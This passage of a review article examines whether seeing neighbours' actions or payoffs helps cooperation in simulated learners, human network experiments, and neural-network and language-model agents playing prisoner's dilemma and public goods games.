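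A third approach is to vary the table within groups of a given size. Barbosa, Costa and colleagues, in *Emergence of Cooperation in N-Person Dilemmas through Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, gave learners in a public goods game one of these states:

| What the agent sees | Rows in a group of N | Rows in a group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Its own last action and what most others did | 4 | 4 |
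| The number of cooperators | N + 1 | 6 |
| Its own last action and the number of cooperators | 2N | 10 |

Larger groups cooperated less with every type of learner, including learners whose tables do not grow with group size. But Barbosa and colleagues kept the synergy factor at 2 while varying group size. A contributor gets back two thirds of its contribution in a group of three but only two fifths in a group of five, so larger groups also faced a stronger dilemma.

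These experiments don't show what caused the peak at three neighbours. A cleaner version of Ku and colleagues' experiment would give every agent the same four mutual partners and average its payoff over all four. Each agent would observe four agents, and its state would be the number of cooperators among them. The experiment would vary how many of the four were its partners, from none to all, and the rest would be strangers in a distant part of the lattice. Every table would then have five rows, and only the amount of information about partners would vary.

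If cooperation still peaked when agents observed two or three of their partners, a moderate amount of information would be best. If it rose steadily, the decline in the original experiment would have to come from the number of partners or the size of the table. A second set of runs could leave out the strangers, so that an agent observing two partners had only three rows. Comparing the two sets would show how the extra rows affect cooperation.

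### Neighbourhood size among imitators

Large neighbourhoods also destroy cooperation among imitators, but in their case by removing network reciprocity. In *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli, 2004), agents choose how much to invest in helping their neighbours, and copy the investment of the neighbour with the highest payoff. The average investment settled at about 1.05 with 8 or 24 neighbours, fell to 0.85 with 48 and 0.6 with 80, then collapsed to about 0.04 with 120 (five sites in every direction). A larger neighbourhood puts more defectors within reach of a cooperator near the edge of a cluster, and their high payoffs lead it to copy them.

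Cooperation collapses above a threshold number of neighbours, with no peak at an intermediate number. The threshold depends on clustering, which is how often two neighbours of an agent are also neighbours of each other. Cooperation disappeared at an average of about 20 neighbours on random networks, which have little clustering, but did not disappear until about 150 on highly clustered networks modelled on human acquaintance.

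In *Cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with two types of players*, Szabó and Szolnoki (2008) compared imitators with 4, 8 and 24 neighbours in the weak dilemma at T = 1.05, using averaged payoffs. Cooperation peaked with 8 neighbours and died out with 24. They attribute the advantage of 8 to overlapping triangles. Adjacent agents have no neighbours in common on a lattice with only the four nearest neighbours, but they share some once diagonal neighbours are included, so cooperators can support one another in compact groups. With 24 neighbours, the lattice behaves more like a well-mixed population.

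Triangles cannot explain why cooperation among Q-learners peaks at three neighbours, because no triangles form with that number. Triangles do form with five to eight neighbours, but the Q-learners cooperated less there. The two peaks therefore look alike but probably have different causes, as Ku and colleagues also conclude.

### Playing with some agents and learning from others

In imitation models, agents can play with one set of neighbours and learn from another. Ifti and colleagues found that cooperation broke down when the radii of these two neighbourhoods differed by more than about half a site, regardless of which was larger. Their remark that both too little and too much information favour defection refers to this mismatch, not to the overall size of the neighbourhood.

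*Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (Wu and Wang, 2007) reports nearly the opposite result. Agents always played with their four nearest neighbours but could use the Fermi rule to copy agents further away. Cooperation was highest when agents could learn from their partners and the next-nearest agents. When they could learn from the whole population and updated one at a time, cooperators died out at any positive b.

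A wider view helped only in very weak dilemmas. Wu and Wang illustrate this at b = 0.017 and b = 0.023, where a partner gains roughly 60 and 44 times what the cooperator gives up. They also cite work by Ohtsuki and colleagues in which cooperation did best when agents played with and learned from the same neighbours. That result assumes weak selection, whereas Wu and Wang's agents respond strongly to payoffs and Ifti and colleagues' agents always copy the best earner. The best range for learning thus seems to depend on how agents copy.

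*Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the cleaner design. An agent plays with all d of its neighbours, but when it revises its action it consults only s of them, chosen at random. It copies one of these with a probability that rises with that neighbour's payoff. It may also count its own payoff, in which case it sometimes keeps its current action. The partners and the payoffs stay the same while s varies.

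For a large population with four neighbours each, their formulas give these conditions for selection to favour cooperation:

| Neighbours consulted | If the agent weighs its own payoff equally with each neighbour's | If it ignores its own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Payoffs make no difference |
| 2 | b < 1/9 | b < 1/3 |
| 3 | b < 1/6 | b < 1/3 |
| 4 | b < 1/5 | b < 1/3 |

In these pairwise games, consulting more neighbours either helps cooperation or makes no difference beyond the second. There is no intermediate optimum.

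Wang and colleagues explain this by who competes with whom. An agent that consults one neighbour compares that neighbour only with itself, and a contest between adjacent agents favours the defector, as under birth-death updating. An agent that consults several neighbours also compares them with one another, and a cooperator can win that contest, as under death-birth updating. Consulting more neighbours gives this second kind of contest more weight. If agents ignore their own payoffs, only the second kind occurs, and the number of neighbours consulted makes no difference as long as it is at least two.

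Agents in this model see their neighbours' payoffs, which Ku and colleagues' learners never see. The result therefore concerns how widely an agent should look for someone to copy, and does not predict what would happen if Q-learners observed more of their partners' actions.

In public goods games, Wang and colleagues find that consulting more neighbours can make cooperation harder if the network has little clustering. By their formula, however, this can happen only in a population of fewer than (d² + d + 2)/2 agents, where d is the number of neighbours each agent has. This limit is 11 agents for d = 4 and 79 for d = 12. On lattices with thousands of agents, consulting more neighbours never raises the synergy factor that cooperation requires.

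## Do people respond to their neighbours' actions, and does it make them cooperate?

Simulated agents respond to whatever their programmer chooses, but people may respond to something else. Between 2010 and 2014, several teams published experiments in which people played a prisoner's dilemma for money on a network. In each round, participants had to take the same action against all their neighbours. They then saw what every neighbour had done and earned, so they had all the information that any model in the earlier sections needs.

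### Cooperation on fixed networks

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) divided 400 German students into 25 groups of 16 and placed each group on a 4 × 4 lattice. The payoffs, between 0 and 40 euro cents per neighbour, were equivalent to b = 0.5. In 15 groups, everyone kept the same four neighbours for 25 rounds. In the other ten, the computer moved everyone to a random site after each round, and the participants knew this.

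If cooperators survive by clustering, the groups with fixed neighbours should have cooperated more. They started at 70.0% cooperation and the shuffled groups at 70.6%. Cooperation then fell in both, and after correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between them was not significant in any round.

A lattice of 16 people leaves little room for clusters. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13 × 13 lattice, where each had eight neighbours and played a weak dilemma modelled on Nowak and May's. In their simulations of agents that copy the best earner on a lattice of this size, cooperation either vanished or became nearly complete. Among the students, cooperation instead began above 50% and settled near 20% after about 25 rounds. The students then played 60 rounds with shuffled neighbours, cooperating about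 20% of the time throughout. When they returned to a fixed lattice, cooperation restarted at 32% and soon fell to the same level.

The largest of these experiments had 1,229 participants. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, put 625 of them on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on a network with hubs, where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks, and the two curves nearly coincided, although imitation models had suggested that hubs should be especially good for cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, had predicted this result with a simulation. Its agents had the mix of behaviours that earlier experiments had found in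 people, and they cooperated equally on every network and in a well-mixed population.

The two Spanish experiments are weaker than the German one in one respect, because their shuffled rounds came after the fixed rounds and used the same people, who had by then seen cooperation decline. Only the German experiment compared fixed and shuffled neighbours in separate groups.

### A network that did help

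Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that these experiments had used the wrong payoffs. Under the rule derived by Ohtsuki and colleagues, a network favours cooperation only if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours. Neither experiment met this condition. In the German experiment, the ratio was 3 and people had four neighbours. In the Madrid experiment, a generalised version of the ratio, suited to the weak dilemma, was 5.67 and people had eight neighbours.

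Rand and colleagues therefore placed 109 Yale students on rings, where each had two neighbours, and set the ratio at 6 (b = 0.2). Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when the computer shuffled everyone's position each round.

A second experiment recruited 1,163 people online for games of 15 rounds. The ratio and the number of neighbours were each set to 2, 4 or 6, giving nine combinations. In the three where the ratio was larger than the number of neighbours, cooperation dipped at first and then levelled off. In the other six it kept falling. Shuffling people's positions made cooperation decline even in the three favourable combinations. Where cooperation lasted, cooperators had formed clusters, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

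| Experiment | Participants | Neighbours | Benefit-to-cost ratio | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 400 | 4 | 3 | From 70% to roughly 15% |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.67 (generalised) | From above 50% to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 1,229 | 4, or 2 to 16 | 5.67 (generalised) | From about 60% to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 109 | 2 | 6 | High and stable |
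| Rand and colleagues, online | 1,163 | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | Stable only if the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours |

The third row does not fit the rule. On the lattice of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, the ratio of 5.67 exceeds the number of neighbours, which is four, yet cooperation fell. Rand and colleagues object that this experiment ran each network only once. This is fair, but the evidence for the rule still comes mainly from their own two experiments, and the online games were too short to show whether cooperation would have lasted.

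The rule also comes from a model in which agents copy successful neighbours. If people don't do that, something else must explain why the ratio mattered.

### What participants responded to

In the three lattice experiments, between 63% and 76% of choices matched what the best earner in the neighbourhood had just done. This does not by itself show that people copy, because there are only two actions and the best earner is nearly always a defector, so anyone who defects for any reason will usually match.

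*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) measured how often participants' choices would match the best earner's in their neighbourhood by chance. It kept each participant's sequence of choices but moved the participants to random places on the lattice, so that the new "neighbours" had never influenced each other. Choices matched the best earner's about as often as before the move. An earlier analysis of the German data alone had found slightly more matches than expected by chance. In the Madrid questionnaire, no participant reported imitating the best neighbour.

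People might still copy in a less rigid way, becoming more likely to switch as the other action's payoff advantage grows. The German data fit this pattern closely. But payoff gaps depend on how many neighbours cooperate. A cooperator in that experiment earned 30 cents with one cooperating neighbour and 90 with three, so the cooperators who trailed furthest behind also tended to have few cooperating neighbours. When Grujić and colleagues, in a 2014 analysis, compared only situations with the same number of cooperating neighbours, the size of the gap no longer predicted whether people switched.

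They also compared the two explanations in simulations. Agents that responded only to their neighbours' actions produced a curve that looked like copying, but agents that copied did not reproduce the way people responded to actions. In the experiment with 1,229 people, too, the payoffs participants saw around them did not predict their next move.

The number of neighbours who had cooperated, together with the participant's own last action, predicted whether participants cooperated. Grujić and colleagues named this pattern "moody conditional cooperation" in their 2010 paper. Conditional cooperation, already familiar from public goods experiments, means cooperating more when others have cooperated more. Moody conditional cooperators do this mainly after they have cooperated themselves. In the second fixed phase in Madrid, participants who had just cooperated were more likely than not to do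 so again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected seldom cooperated, and did so slightly less often when more of their neighbours had cooperated.

In that phase, Grujić and colleagues classed 91 of the 169 participants as moody conditional cooperators. Another 69 always or mostly defected, and nine always or mostly cooperated.

People do respond to what their neighbours do, or at least behave as if they did, but the response does not sustain cooperation. A cooperator among defectors soon starts defecting. Cooperative neighbours do not then get that player to cooperate again, and the player's defection discourages them from cooperating. People also break up clusters of cooperators for no visible reason. In the German experiment, cooperators whose four neighbours had all cooperated still defected in the next round 28% of the time, although this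 rests on only 45 cases.

### Does the pattern come from reciprocity?

If people cooperate to reward cooperative neighbours, they should stop when they are unlikely to meet those neighbours again. The Madrid results fit this prediction. On the fixed lattice, conditional cooperators who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again the more cooperation they had seen, but this relationship reversed when neighbours were shuffled. Grujić and colleagues took this as a sign of direct reciprocity.

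The German data point the other way. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, found moody conditional cooperation in both treatments, with no significant difference between them. Participants in the shuffled groups did not even know what their new neighbours had done in the previous round. They were responding to people most of whom they were about to leave. (Without separating choices by the participant's own last action, the number of cooperating neighbours had no significant effect at all, because the two halves of the pattern cancelled out.)

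The results may differ because the Madrid participants had already played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours before the shuffling began, while the German participants had not. Even so, the German result suggests that something besides rewarding and punishing neighbours can produce the pattern.

### A learner that sees only its own payoff

The rival explanation is that people learn from their own payoffs and ignore what others do. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) developed this explanation in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, using the Bush-Mosteller model, a learning rule from the 1950s related to the aspiration rules in evolutionary models.

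The agent stores one number, its probability p of cooperating. After each round it compares its payoff π (here an average over its neighbours) with a fixed target A:

$$s = \tanh\left[\beta(\pi - A)\right]$$

The result s lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the agent is satisfied and negative if it is not, and β sets how sharply satisfaction depends on the payoff. The agent then makes its last action more likely if it was satisfied and less likely if it was not:

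$$p_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} p + (1-p)\,s & \text{after cooperating, if } s \ge 0 \\ p + p\,s & \text{after cooperating, if } s < 0 \\ p - p\,s & \text{after defecting, if } s \ge 0 \\ p - (1-p)\,s & \text{after defecting, if } s < 0 \end{cases}$$

The factors p and 1 − p keep the probability between 0 and 1. Nothing in the formula refers to a neighbour's action.

Ezaki and colleagues use the payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Suppose β = 0.4, A = 0.5 and an agent with p = 0.5 has just cooperated. If three of its four neighbours also cooperated, its average payoff is 9/4 = 2.25, so s = tanh(0.4 × (2.25 − 0.5)) = 0.60 and p rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80. If no neighbour cooperated, its payoff is 0, so s = −0.20 and p falls to 0.40.

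The same calculation for every case gives this table:

| Neighbours that cooperated | New p after cooperating | New p after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

An observer who recorded only actions would call this agent a moody conditional cooperator. After cooperating, it cooperates more when more of its neighbours did, and after defecting, it cooperates less when more of them did, because cooperative neighbours raise the payoff of whichever action it took. In a real run the second column would be flatter, because an agent that defects usually has a low p already, so p has little room to fall.

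Ezaki and colleagues simulated 100 such agents on a lattice for 25 rounds, with a 20% chance of doing the opposite of what they intended. Cooperation fell over the first 20 rounds or so and then levelled off, much as it does among people. The moody pattern was clear when the target A was between 0 and 1 and β was not too small. It also appeared on random networks, in separate groups of five, and when up to half the population always defected.

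A target between 0 and 1 is above the payoff for being exploited but below the payoff for mutual defection, so an agent with that target is content with almost anything except cooperating alone. If the target is between 1 and 3, the rule becomes a noisy version of win-stay, lose-shift. Agents then cooperate more after defecting than after cooperating, whereas people do not. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that low targets may have evolved as a protection against people who always defect. Win-stay, lose-shift doesn't protect against them, because an agent using it cooperates with a constant defector every other round.

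The earlier data do not obviously rule out this explanation. In 2010, Grujić and colleagues considered whether participants were simply learning to defect. They found almost the same pattern of responses in the first 20 rounds as in the last 20, and took this as evidence against it. But Bush-Mosteller agents do not simply drift towards defection, because their cooperation also levels off.

### Fitting the two explanations to people

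Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, tested the explanations on 200 Japanese students in groups of four. Each student played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 of a public goods game. Half kept the same three partners throughout each game, and the other half got new partners every round. Everyone saw the last decisions and earnings of their current group members, including new ones.

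They then fitted four models to the choices. A conditional cooperation model predicts each choice from what the others did in the previous round, and a moody version adds the participant's own last action. The Bush-Mosteller and Roth-Erev models don't use the others' actions. The Roth-Erev model keeps a running score for each action based on past payoffs and picks actions with higher scores more often.

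The table gives each model's Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Lower is better, and only values in the same row are comparable.

| Game and partners | Conditional cooperation | Moody conditional cooperation | Bush-Mosteller | Roth-Erev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, fixed | 2,423 | 2,037 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, changing | 2,279 | 1,869 | 1,522 | 1,611 |
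| Public goods game, fixed | 1,316 | 715 | 820 | 745 |
| Public goods game, changing | 757 | −160 | −218 | −222 |

A payoff-based model performs best in three of the four rows, and the moody model performs best in the public goods game with fixed partners. Horita and colleagues cautiously conclude that the learning models describe people about as accurately as moody conditional cooperation does.

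Even this result may overstate how well the learning models explain behaviour, because they have a longer memory. A Bush-Mosteller agent's p depends on everything that has happened to it, so after a few rounds it can reflect that a particular participant nearly always defects. The two conditional models use only the last round and apply the same formula to everyone. Since people differ a great deal in how often they cooperate, a model with memory would probably fit better even if payoffs did not affect their choices.

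The fitted targets support this suspicion. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lowest possible payoff was 10 yen, for cooperating alone, and mutual defection left everyone with their 25 yen. The theory of Ezaki and colleagues requires a target between these amounts. The fitted target was below 10 yen, so every payoff exceeded it and made the model's agents more likely to repeat their last action. The fitted model therefore describes a habit that good payoffs strengthen faster than bad ones, rather than a person who gives up cooperating after being exploited.

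The students were also moody in a different way from earlier participants. With fixed partners, they cooperated more when others had cooperated, even after they had defected themselves. A single Bush-Mosteller update has the opposite effect, because a satisfied defector whose partners cooperated becomes more likely to defect. Horita and colleagues report that simulations of the fitted models nevertheless reproduced the observed patterns. This could happen if members of a cooperative group all have a high p, so that even those who have just defected are fairly likely to cooperate next.

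### One threshold, three explanations

Payoff-based learning may also explain why a fixed network helped in some experiments and not in others. Ezaki and Masuda simulated Bush-Mosteller agents to try to reproduce the results of Rand and colleagues, and found that a fixed ring raised cooperation provided that the benefit-to-cost ratio was high and neighbours were few. Where a fixed network raised cooperation, cooperators also tended to have more cooperative neighbours than defectors had.

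Ezaki and Masuda object to the imitation theory behind the original rule because it concerns the chance that a whole population ends up cooperating when payoffs hardly influence anyone, and neither condition resembles a laboratory game. They simulated only two ratios, 2 and 6, so their results show the right tendency but do not test the exact threshold.

It is hard to learn anything from that threshold, because the imitation theory is not the only one that gives it. Suppose a cooperator gives up c per neighbour and provides each of its k neighbours with a benefit B. If one neighbour cooperates, the cooperator earns B − kc in total, which is positive exactly when B/c exceeds k. A learner whose target is the payoff for mutual defection, which is 0 here, therefore stays satisfied with just one cooperating neighbour under the same condition.

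Reciprocity gives the same condition. A player who defects for one round saves kc, but loses B if one neighbour retaliates for one round. Ignoring any discounting of the later loss, retaliation by a single neighbour therefore outweighs the saving exactly when B/c exceeds k.

Rand and colleagues argue that repeated play cannot fully explain the stable cooperation they saw, because people in the unfavourable combinations also met the same neighbours repeatedly and cooperation still declined. But in those combinations, retaliation by one neighbour was too weak to deter anyone from defecting. The results fit copying, payoff-based learning and reciprocity equally well, and a payoff-based learner does not need to watch its neighbours.

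### What choices alone can reveal

In these experiments, as in the lattice models, a participant's action and payoff together determine how many neighbours cooperated, and the action and the number of cooperating neighbours determine the payoff. Every rule based on "my last action and my last payoff" is therefore equivalent to one based on "my last action and the number of neighbours who cooperated". The two rules make identical choices in every round, so more data would not tell them apart. When one model fits better than another, the reason must be some other difference, such as the length of its memory or the shape of its response.

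Participants' choices can still show whether they use their neighbours' earnings. A neighbour's earnings depend partly on that neighbour's other neighbours, so participants cannot work them out from their own payoffs, and any use of them would show up in participants' choices. The lattice experiments found no sign of this once the analysis took actions into account. This is evidence against copying based on earnings, but it does not show whether people watch their neighbours' actions.

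A Bush-Mosteller agent responds to a given payoff in the same way whether or not it will meet the same partners again. But in the prisoner's dilemma of Horita and colleagues, people cooperated conditionally with fixed partners and not with changing ones, and something similar happened in Madrid. Horita and colleagues fitted their models separately to the two treatments, so the parameters could have absorbed any such difference. The simplest reading is that people consider at least whether they will meet the same partners again, which the learning model leaves out. They could do so while still judging those partners only by how much they themselves earn.

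Telling the twins apart requires an experimenter to change what people can see.

### Showing choices and showing earnings

Economists have often varied what participants learn about others' choices and earnings, mostly in groups and not on networks. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) pooled results from dozens of experiments with fixed groups. Some used public goods games and others oligopoly games, where cooperating means colluding to keep profits high. In both, showing participants what everyone earned reduced cooperation. Showing them what everyone chose tended to increase it, though the size of this effect differed between the two kinds of game.

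That would explain why giving people more information about others has no single effect. Seeing others' choices can reassure a conditional cooperator that contributing is normal, while seeing their earnings shows that free-riders are doing better. The difference in earnings was large and visible in the lattice experiments, where a full defector could earn twice as much as a full cooperator, according to the 2014 analysis by Grujić and colleagues. However, a meta-study compares experiments that also differ in other ways, so it is weaker evidence than a single experiment that changes only the information shown to players.

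*Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, 2015) compares several rules as explanations of the choices participants made when given different amounts of information. The best explanation was that people try to raise their own income by trial and error. Conditional cooperation disappeared when the experiment made the consequences of contributing clearer, which suggests that some apparent reciprocity is confusion about the game.

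The rule in the 2015 study was a form of directional learning, in which people who raise their contribution and earn more then raise it again. Horita and colleagues fitted such a rule to their own public goods data, and it did worse than all four models in the table above. They attribute the disagreement mainly to statistical method. The 2015 study tested whether the rule helped to predict changes in contributions alongside other rules, whereas Horita and colleagues tested how well each model predicted contributions by itself.

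The experiment by Burton-Chellew and Guérin, with 616 participants, comes closest to distinguishing self-regarding from neighbour-aware rules, because it varied information about a participant's own earnings independently of information about the others' contributions. Seeing one's own earnings made cooperation decline faster, which fits payoff-based learning. Seeing what the others had contributed made little or no difference, whereas in the meta-study showing choices tended to increase cooperation.

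Showing earnings could have a different effect on a network than in a single group. Within a single group, a free-rider always earns more than a contributor, so participants who see earnings always see that free-riding pays more. In the favourable combinations of Rand and colleagues, cooperators had clustered and earned about as much as defectors, so seeing earnings would have discouraged them less. Rand and colleagues count hidden earnings as an obstacle to cooperation, noting that participants in several earlier network experiments could not see what their neighbours earned and so could not copy the successful ones.

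None of the network experiments described here varied what participants could see while keeping the game the same. Such an experiment would show the neighbours' actions to only half of the groups. It would also have to make earnings less informative, for instance by adding a random amount to each payment, because participants could otherwise work out from their earnings how many neighbours had cooperated. If people watch their neighbours, the groups shown the actions should respond to them and ignore the random amounts. If people learn from payoffs instead, they should repeat their last action after a lucky payment, whatever their neighbours did.

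## Does observing others help neural-network and language-model agents cooperate?

Experimenters can control exactly what information each artificial agent receives, whereas people can infer information that is hidden from them. Even so, few studies of neural-network or language-model agents vary only what the agents observe.

Deep reinforcement learning replaces a Q-learner's table with a neural network, which estimates the value of each action from a long list of inputs. A language-model agent receives the rules and the record of past rounds as text, then writes its choice. It usually learns nothing between rounds, so an earlier round affects its choice only if the text still contains that round.

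Observation most clearly helps these agents cooperate when they respond to a partner they will meet again. There is mixed evidence that it helps them choose partners, and weak evidence that it helps them judge strangers by their records.

### Choosing partners

In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ren and Zeng trained 900 agents to play the weak prisoner's dilemma on a lattice. Each agent uses one neural network to decide whether to cooperate and another to decide which neighbours to play with. The first network receives the actions of the agent and its four neighbours in each of the last four rounds, 20 actions in all. A table covering every combination of these actions would need over a million rows. The second network also receives the agent's earlier choices of partner. Two neighbours play only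 if each chooses the other.

Almost all the agents cooperated when the temptation T was 1.2, but only 29% did at T = 1.26. In a comparable model of imitators, 54% cooperated at T = 1.1. Early in training, two neighbouring cooperators played each other 77% of the time, while two neighbouring defectors did so 45% of the time, so the agents were learning to avoid defectors.

None of the comparisons in the study isolates observation. The imitators use a different learning rule and also cannot choose partners. Ren and Zeng also trained agents that learned only whether to cooperate, and these did worse, which is evidence that choosing partners helps. In a third comparison, which varied memory, agents that remembered four rounds kept cooperating when T rose from 1.2 to 1.22, while cooperation among agents that used only the latest round fell from 0.64 to 0.19. But the setting that lengthens an agent's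 memory also makes its reward depend on more past payoffs.

The reward itself also favours cooperation among cooperators. If n of an agent's four neighbours took the same action as the agent, its reward is

$$\frac{(n+1)\,\pi - (4-n)\,\bar\pi_{\text{other}}}{5}$$

where π is the agent's own payoff and the barred term is the average payoff that the other action earned across the population. Suppose T = 1.2, three neighbours cooperate and the agent plays all four. Cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 3.6. With the average payoffs that Ren and Zeng report at this T (3.52 for cooperators and 1.44 for defectors), and ignoring earlier rounds, the reward is 2.11 for cooperating and −0.67 for defecting. If three neighbours defect instead, defecting brings the higher reward. The agents therefore learn partly to do what most of their neighbours do, and inside a cluster of cooperators they no longer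 face a dilemma.

Choosing partners can protect cooperators, but knowing who the partners are can also help defectors find victims, as it did in Son and colleagues' experiment.

### Making contributions visible

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, varied what people and neural-network agents could see in the game Clean Up. Five players share an orchard and a river. Players earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow more slowly as the river fills with pollution. A player who leaves to clean the river picks no apples while away. Players can also fine one another.

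In the identifiable condition, each human participant had a different colour, and everyone saw how much each player had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and participants saw only their own cleaning record. Both conditions used the same game and payment rule.

| | Cleaning steps, identifiable | Cleaning steps, anonymous | Group's points, identifiable | Group's points, anonymous |
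|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 396 | 337 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Neural-network agents | 422 | 299 | 604 | 339 |

This is good evidence that visibility raised cooperation among the 120 people, but it does not show whether they were responding to what they saw or to being seen. Participants said they cared more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 1.8 when they were not). In repeated-game theory, too, observation changes the behaviour of the player being observed.

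The agents' result is weaker evidence about the effect of observation, because McKee and colleagues built a concern for reputation into the agents' reward. An agent loses about 2.7 points for each unit by which its recent cleaning falls short of the group's average, and about 0.2 for each unit by which it exceeds the average. In the anonymous condition, agents receive information only about players within nine spaces, so anonymity changes their reward as well as their input. As in the lattice models with reputation, the extra cooperation may come from the agents' goals. McKee and colleagues note that standard learners of this kind, which maximise only their own points, fail to solve such collective problems.

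### Responding to a partner

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, measured how five models respond to the last round of a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. They described each possible outcome to each model 50 times and recorded how often it then cooperated. The last column of the table, calculated from these frequencies, gives the average time two copies of the model would take to resume mutual cooperation if one defected by mistake and neither made another mistake.

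| Model | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected | Rounds to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Never (they alternate) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | About 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never (both defect) |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | About 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | About 4 |

All five models respond to their partner's action, and all but Llama also depend heavily on their own action. GPT-4o plays the grim strategy. Claude's rule is known as "Forgiver", but two Forgivers handle a mistake no better than two tit-for-tat players, because they take turns retaliating. So seeing both actions does not guarantee stable cooperation.

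Whether the models cooperate also depends on the goal they are given. The original instructions did not specify one. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always, even though they still received the same information about the partner.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing observation, because they varied how many past rounds of every player's actions a model could see, from 0 to 80. Two or three copies of the same model played for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in two of their four games.

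| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: 0 rounds visible | 1 round | 80 rounds | Public goods game: 0 rounds visible | 1 round | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 100 | 100 | 8 | 0 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 99 | 21 | 4 | 47 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 73 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 54 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 90 | 46 |
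| Mistral-7B | 82 | 100 | 85 | 66 | 100 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37 | 100 | 100 | 11 | 100 | 98 |

Showing models a single round raised cooperation in 13 of these 14 cases, often greatly. But that round included the model's own last action and everyone else's, so the comparison resembles one between stateless and joint-state learners. It cannot show whether a model that saw only its own past would have cooperated as much.

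Gemma's jump to 100% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is also suspicious. The opening round has no history to show, so if the average includes that round, both copies cooperated before they had seen anything. Something else in the set-up, such as the prospect of a visible record, would then also have mattered.

Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Liu and colleagues think this happens because one defection provokes retaliation, and both stay visible in the text for many rounds. They tested this in a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. When they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented mutual cooperation, real cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried. The text was as long as before, so its content had caused the drop in cooperation. A Q-learner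 with a table too large to fill has a different problem.

This is the strongest evidence that language models respond to what they see of others, and that this response can reduce cooperation. The same holds when players in one group see different amounts of history. In a three-player public goods game, Liu and colleagues put one copy of GPT-OSS-20B that saw two rounds with two copies that saw 80. The copy with the short history cooperated 33 percentage points more.

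How a model reasons about the record also affects whether it cooperates. With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it gave only its decision, but only 7% of the time when it first wrote out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, which raised its cooperation in the public goods game with 80 visible rounds from 50% to almost 100%. They selected the examples for their reasoning, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever the record contained.

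Language models can cooperate at a high rate without adjusting to whether their partner stays the same. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares small open models with people in games where players either kept the same partner or changed partners. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner, as reciprocity predicts. Most of the models either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or did the opposite of what people did, cooperating more when partners changed.

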